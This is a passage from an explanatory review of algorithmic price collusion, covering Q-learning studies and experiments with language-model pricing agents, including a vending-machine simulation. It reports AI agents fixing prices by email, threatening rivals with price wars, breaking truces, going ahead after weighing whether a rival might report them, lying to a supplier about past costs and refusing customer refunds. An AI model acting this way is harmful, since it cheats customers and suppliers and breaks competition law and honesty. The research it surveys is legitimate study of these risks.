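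When the sellers later start undercutting each other, they reach these overvalued low prices, earn less than estimated, and jump back to high prices. Each round of undercutting reduces the inflated estimates a little, but random experiments with low prices inflate them again. Xu and Zhao found that preventing just one of the two programs from exploring unprofitable prices was enough for competition to emerge in a manageable time, so the kind of exploration matters as well as the amount.

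### Price experiments that ignore the rival

Instead of using Q-learning, a firm could test several prices to see which earns the most. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that do this with a method called Upper Confidence Bound, which favours prices with high average profits but adds a bonus for those tried less often. Banchio and Mantegazza describe the finding as prices above the competitive level, sustained by coordinated experiments. The coordination arises without anyone arranging it, because the method involves no random choices and two sellers that use it and see similar results will tend to test the same prices at the same time.

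Each seller's experiment leaves out its rival's price, which can mislead the seller about how customers respond to its own. In the two-seller logit market from the Q-learning experiment, a seller that raises its price from the competitive 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92 loses about 73% of its sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only about 23% if the rival makes the same increase. A seller whose experiments happen to coincide with its rival's will conclude that customers barely mind a higher price, because it mistakes the effect of both prices changing for the effect of its own. Experiments at independently chosen times would avoid this error, because the rival's price would on average be the same at each price the seller tested.

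### Did the original programs really collude?

The programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues may also have failed to learn, despite their apparent punishments. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel make the most detailed case for doubt in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduced the 15 prices to two, the competitive and the monopoly price, and kept the one-period memory. A strategy then needs only four instructions, one for each pair of prices the sellers might have charged last period. That leaves 16 possible strategies, few enough to check every pair of strategies.

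Only three pairs of strategies are equilibria: both sellers always charge the low price, both follow the trigger strategy, or both use "win-stay, lose-shift". A seller using win-stay, lose-shift charges the high price after periods in which the two prices matched and the low price after periods in which they differed. A price cut therefore leads to one period of low prices as punishment, after which both sellers return to the high price. Of 1,000 simulated pairs of sellers, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% in the trigger strategy, and 3.6% in always charging the low price, while about 53% reached no equilibrium. By the end, both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so enforced equilibria cannot account for all the high prices.

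That classification is strict, because a pair of strategies counts as an equilibrium only if each is a best response to the other in all four situations, including ones that never arise in normal play. Some of the 53% may therefore still deter cheating. Suppose one seller uses win-stay, lose-shift and the other uses the same strategy, except that it returns to the high price right after it cheats. Either seller would lose more than it gained by cutting its price, but the pair would not count as an equilibrium.

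Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also question the test in which the economists forced one program to cut its price. They construct a pair of strategies in which the first seller's cut leads both to charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. The cut is unprofitable, and the price record looks like punishment and forgiveness. But the first seller would never respond to a cut by the second, so the second could undercut it forever. The example shows that forcing one seller to cut its price does not test whether the other is also deterred from doing so.

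The original study compared its programs' strategies with best responses, which partly addresses whether rivals punished price cuts. Programs that fell short of a best response gave up only about 0.2% of profit on average, whereas the second seller in the constructed example could raise its profit by 9% by undercutting permanently. Losses as small as 0.2% would be surprising if many of the programs faced rivals that let price cuts go unpunished.

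Other parts of the critique concern whether firms would benefit. Prices drawn at random from the original grid average 1.70, well above the competitive price of 1.47, and random pricing alone produces a profit index of about 0.5. The programs choose almost entirely at random during the early periods, which are the only ones that matter much to a firm with a discount factor of 0.95. Their early gains therefore come from the choice of grid.

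Q-learning is also not an obvious choice of software. The critics tested it against Exp3, a standard method that picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. They measured discounted profit from the first period onward, using a discount factor of 0.9999 and the same scale as the profit index. Two Q-learning programs scored 0.49 each. When one seller switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37 each, so the choice of software was a prisoner's dilemma. The critics argue that if two firms started identical Q-learning programs with identical settings at the same moment, this would suggest an explicit agreement.

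In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) responded mainly to Asker and colleagues, defending the idea that programs can learn real collusion. They accepted that some high prices are spurious, meaning that the programs are missing chances to earn more, and asked what causes the error. Their test used two sellers of identical goods with a unit cost of 1 and customers who would pay up to 2. Some programs explored only because their starting estimates were too high, as in the worked example. Others started with neutral estimates and sometimes chose prices at random, but did so less often over time.

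| Programs | Optimistic starting values | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
| Memory, but almost no weight on future profit | High | Competitive |
| Memory and enough weight on future profit | | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

Forced price cuts led to punishment in the case at the bottom right, but not where optimistic starting values had produced high prices among programs that lacked memory or patience. So with random exploration, prices rose only when the programs had both memory and patience, which enforcement requires.

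The worked example supports this. A neutral estimate is the average profit against a rival that picks its price at random, which is 0.94 for the low price and 0.5 for the high one. Two programs that start from those estimates charge the low price, 0.5, in every period. Calvano and colleagues think exploration also explains Waltman and Kaymak's result. Waltman and Kaymak's programs began by choosing quantities at random and gradually shifted towards the one that looked best, but the shift seems to have been too fast for them to learn properly.

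The 2023 paper also shows that real collusion can still occur with better updating. Asker and colleagues designed their synchronous programs to assume that rivals would behave competitively. This should have made cooperation harder, but collusion still emerged in settings where enforcement was possible.

Xavier Lambin argues that high prices arise because the programs learn simultaneously, that the apparent punishments are spurious, and that reading them as evidence of collusion has led to misguided policy proposals. Epivent and Lambin noticed that the original programs punished price increases as well as cuts, which gives some reason to doubt that the punishments are collusive. Calvano and colleagues reply that a trigger strategy also does this, but they admit that the behavior is puzzling for programs that learn by trial and error.

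The critics have established that neither a high profit index nor a brief price war after one forced cut is enough to prove collusion. They have also established that Q-learning is far too slow to be a practical way for impatient firms to start colluding. But they have not shown that the original programs' high prices were mostly mistakes. The two-price results cannot settle that question, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel acknowledge that much of the collusion with 15 prices could be real. The defenders better explain why high prices depended on memory and patience when exploration was random. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes more cautiously that whether autonomous collusion threatens competition "remains to be seen".

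### Different remedies for the same price

Suppose both sellers in the worked example have settled on a price of 2, and one switches to a program that updates both estimates. If the high price was a mistake, the new program soon cuts its price to 0.5. The rival then earns nothing at 2, so it cuts its price as well, and both charge 0.5 from then on. If the rival was enforcing a cartel with a trigger strategy, a better program would predict the retaliation and keep charging 2, provided it put enough weight on future profit.

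However, the firm may not want the better software. In the first case, switching earns it 1.25 for one period and 0.625 in every later period, when it could have kept earning 1. By the trigger-strategy formula, switching is profitable only if the firm's discount factor is below 0.4. The rival's ordinary learning lowers the firm's profit as a punishment would, although the rival's program has no punishment strategy. This weakens the argument that firms would soon discard programs that fail to optimise, because a firm might understand the mistake and choose not to correct it.

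A regulator or an online marketplace could intervene by giving programs enough feedback to work out what they would have earned from their other options. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this can prevent spontaneous coupling. The same policy could backfire against a cartel, because experiments by Calzolari and colleagues suggest that feedback revealing rivals' choices could make cheating easier to detect and collusion more profitable.

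## Language models as pricing managers

A language model can set prices in an unfamiliar market without the years of trial and error that make Q-learning impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would also set high prices. They had GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, set prices for both sellers in the two-seller logit market. Nobody told the agents to collude, but by the end of 300 periods they were charging well above the competitive price of 1.47. The March 2026 version of the paper adds a test of a model released two years later.

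### Written notes in place of memory

GPT-4 kept nothing between requests, so each agent received a fresh prompt every period. The prompt gave its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also included notes the agent had written the period before, called "plans" and "insights". The agent explained its reasoning, rewrote the notes and named a price. The notes let it follow a strategy over several periods, such as trying a higher price and then judging the result.

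The agents did not know the demand function or that their rival was also a program, and they could influence each other only through their prices.

The economists compared two versions of the goal. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. In P1, they added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In P2, they suggested "risky or aggressive options" and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars in either version.

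Each version had 21 runs. Over the last 50 periods, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price and the monopoly price of 1.92, and their profits correspond to a Δ of about 0.55. P1 agents charged substantially more, in some runs above the monopoly price, and their profits were close to the monopoly level.

The difference in wording between P1 and P2 seems to have changed how the agents used knowledge they already had. P2 includes a fact about demand that P1 leaves out, but this does not explain the gap, because P1 agents consistently answered yes when the economists asked them whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

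Two variations make the effect of wording look even less predictable. When one seller used P1 and the other P2, both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the P1 agent charged more and earned less than its rival. In the other test, the economists changed P2 to instruct the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. That should have made high prices harder to sustain, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans. The economists speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

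### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high partly because they expected a price cut to start a price war. They split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and P1 agents wrote about 60% of the 221.

That is a tiny share of all the sentences, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the notes affected prices, using a method they call implantation. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 tests, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. The average increase was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents, perhaps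 because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

Implanting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The economists erased the insights in both experiments, so the erasure cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The notes therefore affect prices, and notes that express worry about price wars raise them. But the effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the P2 agents' average price and the competitive price. Each test measured only one period, so the effect might have accumulated if the worry had stayed in the notes for longer.

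In the price records, sellers reacted mildly to their rivals' prices. Under P1, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next period. Showing that agents punish cheating would take a direct test.

Lee's September 2026 experiment with four sellers gives a further reason for caution. DeepSeek agents used the phrase "price war" in their notes in 53% of periods, compared with 26% for Gemini agents and 4% for Claude agents. Yet when all four sellers used the same model, Claude markets were the most profitable of these three and DeepSeek markets the least. Agents may simply write more about price wars when they are in one.

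### What newer models do

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the original results are mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but the average profit gives a Δ of only 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would have a Δ of about 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, between sellers or over time.

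In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reran the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. P1 again led to higher prices and profits than P2. But P2 agents charged less than the competitive price on average, and even with P1 only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. The rerun therefore reproduced the effect of wording better than it reproduced the high prices.

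Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in a similar market. (This is not the Lee who ran the four-seller experiment.) With two sellers, Δ was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5, 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.18 for Mistral 7B. The other five, all small open models, had negative scores. With three sellers, Sonnet's score fell to 0.36 and GPT-5's to 0.27. These averages come from a handful of runs with widely varying results.

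Lee and Park interpret the negative scores as destructive price-cutting. That must be right for Llama 3.1 8B, whose two-seller score of −2.2 implies that it sold below cost. For the other four, the negative scores could also result from prices far above the monopoly level, because the profit index alone does not distinguish the two.

Prices also depend heavily on what an agent can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the logit market, agents that saw a full record of both sellers' prices charged about the monopoly price. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the record with a summary was enough alone to lower prices roughly halfway to the competitive level. When both changes were made and agents revised their pricing only every 50 periods, prices were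 just 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The agents with full records kept prices high even when both sellers offered identical goods. Customers in that market received 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% when both agents worked from summaries of their own results and revised their prices only occasionally.

### Sellers who differ in patience or data

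Most of these experiments gave every seller the same model, goal and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that collusion becomes fragile when sellers differ, as they usually do in practice. It begins with the trigger strategy, which fails if either seller is impatient, however patient the other is.

They then suppose that a seller notices its rival's cheating only with probability ρ. If the cheating goes unnoticed, high prices continue. A seller will cooperate if its own discount factor satisfies

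δ ≥ (πD − πM) / [(πD − πM) + ρ(πM − πN)]

where ρ describes the other seller's ability to detect it. In the two-seller logit market, the threshold rises from 0.39 with certain detection to 0.56 if the rival notices half the time and to 0.87 if it notices one time in ten.

Keppo and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. A firm can run a model of this size on its own computers. The researchers told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents to consider only current profit. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

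| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

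Differences in patience and data lowered prices, as the theory predicts, but by amounts it does not explain. A myopic seller fails the trigger condition at any price above the competitive one, so having one in the market should have eliminated the whole 22% price lift, but it eliminated only a little over half. Withholding price data from one agent eliminated most of the lift, although the theory gives little reason to expect a large effect. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller should be deterred from cutting its price if its rival would notice about one cut in thirty. The agent without price data could still see its own sales, and demand never changed at random, so a sudden loss of customers would have revealed a price cut.

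A difference in model size barely affected the final price, although prices took more than twice as long to converge. Prices never converged in the two pairs that included a Q-learning program, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing language models with Q-learning disrupts collusion entirely. That seems too strong for the pair whose Q-learning program was still learning, because its market ended 8% above the competitive price, slightly more than the pair with unequal data. The 8% figure uses only the cheaper seller's price in the final period.

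### More sellers, and a newer model

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents, and they report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They measure all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The next table compares each market with its own benchmarks.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above own competitive price |
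|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Prices reached the full monopoly level with three sellers. With five, they never settled, and the price shown is the lowest in the final period, but even that was well above the competitive level. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, though less than the published percentages suggest.

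A smaller set of tests used GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was myopic and to 2.09 when only one had data on its rival. Keppo and colleagues note that differences between sellers again lowered prices, but all three prices are above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged 2.31, Δ would be only about 0.14 because so many customers would leave, compared with about 0.97 if both charged 2.00. The difference in patience therefore probably raised the sellers' profits by stopping them from overcharging.

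Two myopic GPT-5 mini agents charged 1.05, far below the 1.47 that would have been best for each. The model seems to have set its price high or low based on patience, without calculating which price would be most profitable.

### Price leadership

Part of the price increase among unequal sellers may not depend on a threat of punishment. In price leadership, one seller holds a high price and the others follow by charging a little less. Suppose one seller in the two-seller logit market keeps its price at 1.63. The other seller then maximizes its current profit by charging about 1.54. It has no reason to drop to 1.47, because it already gets plenty of customers when its rival's price is high.

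| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller at the competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Leader | 1.63 | 0.237 |
| Follower | 1.54 | 0.291 |

Both sellers gain, but the follower gains almost five times as much. The leader could earn 0.252 for one period by cutting its price to 1.50, but the follower would then lower its own price, simply because that would be its best response. A leader that foresees this earns the most by charging about 1.63. The average price is about 8% above the competitive price, close to the 7% and 10% that Keppo and colleagues found among sellers with different data or patience.

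The individual prices in their published examples fit this pattern fairly well. In one run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. In another, the agent without data on its rival stayed at 1.60 while the better-informed agent charged 1.55. Keppo and colleagues treat these outcomes as weakened collusion, but leadership may explain them better, since it can keep prices above the competitive level even when one seller is myopic.

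Economists have studied price leadership among human firms for decades. Lee cites a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which a group of leaders sets the price and the other sellers take it as given. The followers earn more than the leaders because they do not have to restrict their sales.

### Four models from four companies

In Lee's own experiment, all sellers had the same goal and data, but the model varied. The four models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and a Flash model from DeepSeek. Each was its company's cheapest, with reasoning at the lowest available setting. The agents received a shortened version of P1, a table of the last 20 periods, and their own plan and insight, each up to 40 words long.

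Lee tested 11 market compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each one 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows results for the last 50 periods. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Market | Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
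| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Sellers in the GPT markets earned none of the extra profit a monopolist could earn, but the markets were not competitive. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, mostly to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. These runs used GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, and the result may not hold for GPT models in general.

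Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion on average. Δ averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones. The effect depended on which models were mixed. Gemini and DeepSeek together reached 0.73, well above 0.48, the average of their single-model markets. Claude and DeepSeek reached 0.33, below their average of 0.52. The market with all four models fell furthest below its average.

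Opening prices explain much of this. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned at competitive prices. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The sellers in these markets seem more likely to have stopped trying new prices too soon than to have found the most profitable price for a cartel.

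Markets settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep almost any market from settling, even when the other two used Gemini. Markets with only Gemini sellers settled in 19 of 20 runs. Small adjustments by GPT sellers led their rivals to respond, and the GPT sellers then adjusted again.

### The leader earns less

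In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices, yet it earned the least of the three models that captured some monopoly profit. When it competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller would earn about 0.167 and each DeepSeek seller about 0.197.

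Lee regards this as what the theory of price leadership predicts. The division of profit fits the theory, but the leader's motive is less clear. If both Gemini sellers had matched the price of 1.79, all four sellers would have earned about 0.178. Gemini would therefore have gained, provided that DeepSeek did not cut its price again. Yet after period 30, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it. This could be a sensible way to avoid a downward spiral, or it could be inertia. Lee also says the order of earnings was the same in the market with all four models, but Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek there.

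Bichler and colleagues found similar behaviour in a market with identical goods. They describe one agent as holding up an "anchor" price and another as "harvesting" customers below it. In one run, the first agent stayed at the price ceiling for the last 100 periods. The second usually matched that price, but undercut it by one step in a third of the periods and took 66% of the profit. In other runs, the agent that usually posted the higher price sometimes cut it briefly to win back customers.

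This makes it harder to decide who is to blame. Lee points out that an investigator who looks for the firm that raised prices may find the one that gained least, while the firm that gained most may never have raised its price.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile when sellers differ, while Lee finds that mixing models does not by itself reduce it. Keppo and colleagues usually kept the same model and varied its goal or data. Those differences affect whether a high price is worth maintaining and whether a seller can recognise one. Lee varied the model but not the goal or data, which affected where prices started and when they stopped moving.

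The results largely agree where the study designs are most similar. The pair of DeepSeek models of different sizes kept prices about as high as two equal models did, which fits Lee's finding that different models can collude. The Q-learning programs had much the same effect as GPT-5 nano, since in both cases a seller that kept changing its price prevented the market from settling. Keppo and colleagues suggest that language models cannot coordinate with Q-learning programs because the programs cannot interpret the models' price signals, but a simpler explanation is that no seller can follow a price that keeps changing.

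The number of sellers matters too. The main comparisons by Keppo and colleagues involve two sellers, so changing one changes half the market. In Lee's two-model markets, each seller still has another seller using the same model. Every seller used a different model only in the four-model market, where Δ was close to zero. This gives some support to the view that enough variety weakens collusion, but that market also included GPT, so the effects of variety and instability are hard to separate.

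Lee's conclusion that the tendency to collude is a property of the model is too simple. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 in Lee's four-seller market but only 0.19 in the three-seller market that Lee and Park used, although fewer sellers should make collusion easier. Lee and Park showed their agents only the latest prices and total profit so far, didn't let them keep written notes between periods, and averaged profits over the whole run instead of the last 50 periods. Results from Bichler and colleagues also suggest that the information an agent receives can matter as much as its model.

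Lee's evidence on particular mixtures of models is fairly weak. Lee tested seven mixed markets, so some apparent effects will arise by chance, and none remained significant in the main test after correcting for this. The estimated effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed from −0.30 in the first ten runs to +0.43 in the next ten. Lee also acknowledges that the ranking of models may change with the next release.

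Cheap models with minimal reasoning may behave differently from the ones a large retailer would choose. More reasoning does not reliably lower prices, since GPT-5.2 charged high prices at a high reasoning setting, but it may change how the profit is divided. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, two GPT-5.6 Terra agents with reasoning switched off charged the maximum price and split the profit equally. With moderate reasoning, prices stayed almost as high, but one agent took 96% of the profit.

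Most of these markets, like those in the Q-learning experiments, are very simple and hardly change. An agent that freezes its price after 30 periods can do well in such a market, whereas a real shop would soon have to respond to a new supplier price or a change of season.

### Telling agents not to collude

A few words in a prompt may also lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents charged 1.04 instead of 2.31. That price is barely above cost, and each seller would earn only about a tenth of its competitive profit. A firm would therefore have little reason to keep the instruction in its prompt, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether it was there.

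The effect was also much weaker with another model. Garra added a regulatory warning to the prompts of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, and the warning reduced supracompetitive prices without eliminating them. Charging the agents for the expected cost of legal damages worked better, bringing P1 prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller that entered at random had the strongest effect.

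Firms could also refine their prompts in ways that encourage collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the sellers' shared instructions after studying results from many simulated markets, and collusion became stable. A firm that only wanted higher profits might arrive at similar wording by keeping whichever prompt earned the most.

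Asking a model whether it would collude offers a seller little protection. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices. It answered that it would not, and called such conduct illegal and unethical. A careful seller who received this answer could still end up charging supracompetitive prices.

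## Agents that can write to one another

The language-model agents that Fish and colleagues tested could influence each other only through their prices. An agent with an email account can propose a price to its rivals. If they accept, the agents are colluding explicitly. Emails leave a record, so researchers do not have to infer an agreement from prices alone.

Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses.

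### A year with a vending machine

The Arena extends the single-player test in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, keeps the machine stocked and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The simulation lasts a year but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The instructions tell the agent to maximise its profits and say that only its final bank balance counts.

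In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may email each other, trade goods and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. They write under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The market is therefore close to Bertrand's case of identical goods.

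Agents can also use a tool to report a rival for unfair behaviour, or they can email management. But every email to management drew the same automatic reply, that the report "has been received and may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Nothing happened afterwards. An agent that emails management a few times has good reason to conclude that nobody is supervising the market. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how agents would behave at a firm whose compliance staff read the emails.

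### From one Claude model to the next

Andon Labs calls price-fixing agreements between agents "cartels". A cartel in the economists' sense also needs enforcement, which some of these agreements may have lacked.

The first widely reported case involved Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Futurism reported that the model had formed a price cartel, and the blog Claude World added that it had recruited all three of its competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs saw price cartels again with Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

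Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than these models. In one run, it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion and concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination. It then accepted the rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". Other agreements assigned parts of the market to different sellers.

In June, Andon Labs ran five games between Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 proposed every price agreement, Opus 4.8 accepted some and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Because five games is a very small sample, the company also ran a related business simulation 24 times. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. This is still weak evidence of a difference, because equally collusive models would produce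 a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more opportunities to collude. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often per email.

Fable 5 proposed all the price agreements but finished last in the Arena. Two sellers cannot keep prices high if the third refuses to join, because customers look for the cheapest of the three machines. GPT-5.5 could slightly undercut the other two and take most of their customers, so refusing an invitation may have been more profitable than accepting. But Fable 5 also performed poorly without rivals, so its low score may have had more to do with how it ran the business.

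The next Claude model, Opus 5, was much more consistent, proposing or joining price cartels in all six of its games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5's four Arena games, from September, are the latest that Andon Labs has published.

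| Claude model | Rivals | Price agreements in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and one other | Recruited all three rivals |
| Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Proposed every agreement in five games |
| Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a split that would happen only about once in 200 times if the two models were equally likely to collude. However, the rivals also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price in the earlier games, whereas neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded. Opus 5.5 therefore faced rivals that were less willing to collude, although its repeated rejections suggest that it would have turned down more willing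 ones too.

Opus 5.5 could still be dishonest. In one solo run, it reduced the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those amounts. It also refused refunds to customers. Whatever changed between the two releases seems to have affected collusion much more than other misconduct.

### What a promise is worth

In the games with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, Vending Times reports. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. These counts do not show which model was least reliable, because they leave out how many truces each model made. Opus 5 took part in price-fixing in every game, so it probably had more agreements to break.

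Opus 5 did not finish first in the Arena despite breaking them. GPT-5.6 Sol won, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds while Opus 5 paid $8.54. Vending Times and TechRepublic both report $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the competitive games, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure for the solo test.

Game theorists call messages like these cheap talk, because they are free to send and bind nobody. An example shows why a promise to keep prices high is hard to rely on. Suppose three sellers have vending machines side by side, with identical cans of soda that cost them $1 each. Customers buy 30 cans a day, all from the cheapest machine, or split equally if the prices are the same. The sellers agree by email to charge $2, so each sells 10 cans and makes a profit of $10 a day.

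One seller then lowers its price to $1.99. It sells all 30 cans and earns $29.70 a day until the others react. If they take a week, the cheat earns about $138 extra. Whether the cut was worth making depends on what the others do next. The table shows the cheat's profit if 300 days remained when it cut its price.

| Seller's choice | Reaction after a week | Profit over 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep charging $2 | None needed | $3,000 |
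| Cut to $1.99 | The others match $1.99 | $3,109 |
| Cut to $1.99 | The others charge $1 for two weeks, then all return to $2 | $2,998 |
| Cut to $1.99 | The others charge $1 for the rest of the year | $208 |

If the others only match the new price, cheating is profitable, and each seller has the same reason to cut by another cent. A price war at cost has to last two weeks to cancel the gain from one week of cheating. The email agreement does not change any of these figures, and it is not part of the condition for a trigger strategy.

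An agreement can still help sellers choose among the many prices that a threat of punishment could sustain. With one email, sellers can settle on a price in a day. The email can also specify which price cut will count as cheating, how the others will respond, and what the cheater must do to end a price war.

Opus 4.8 used messages in this way, frequently threatening rivals with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed price. It told one that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". Such a threat is also cheap talk, so it works only if the rival believes it. A threat to charge $1 in the example is believable, but a threat to sell below cost is believable only if doing so would bring some later reward. The simulation may offer one, because an agent that cannot pay its daily fee eventually goes bankrupt and leaves its customers to the survivors.

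The fixed end date should make agreements harder to sustain. In the soda example, cutting the price is profitable at any time in the last 20 days, even if the others would respond by charging $1 until the end. Perfectly rational sellers would reason backwards from the last day and never cooperate. The agents evidently did not reason that far. GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own minimum price soon after proposing it, so it was probably not reacting to the approaching end of the year.

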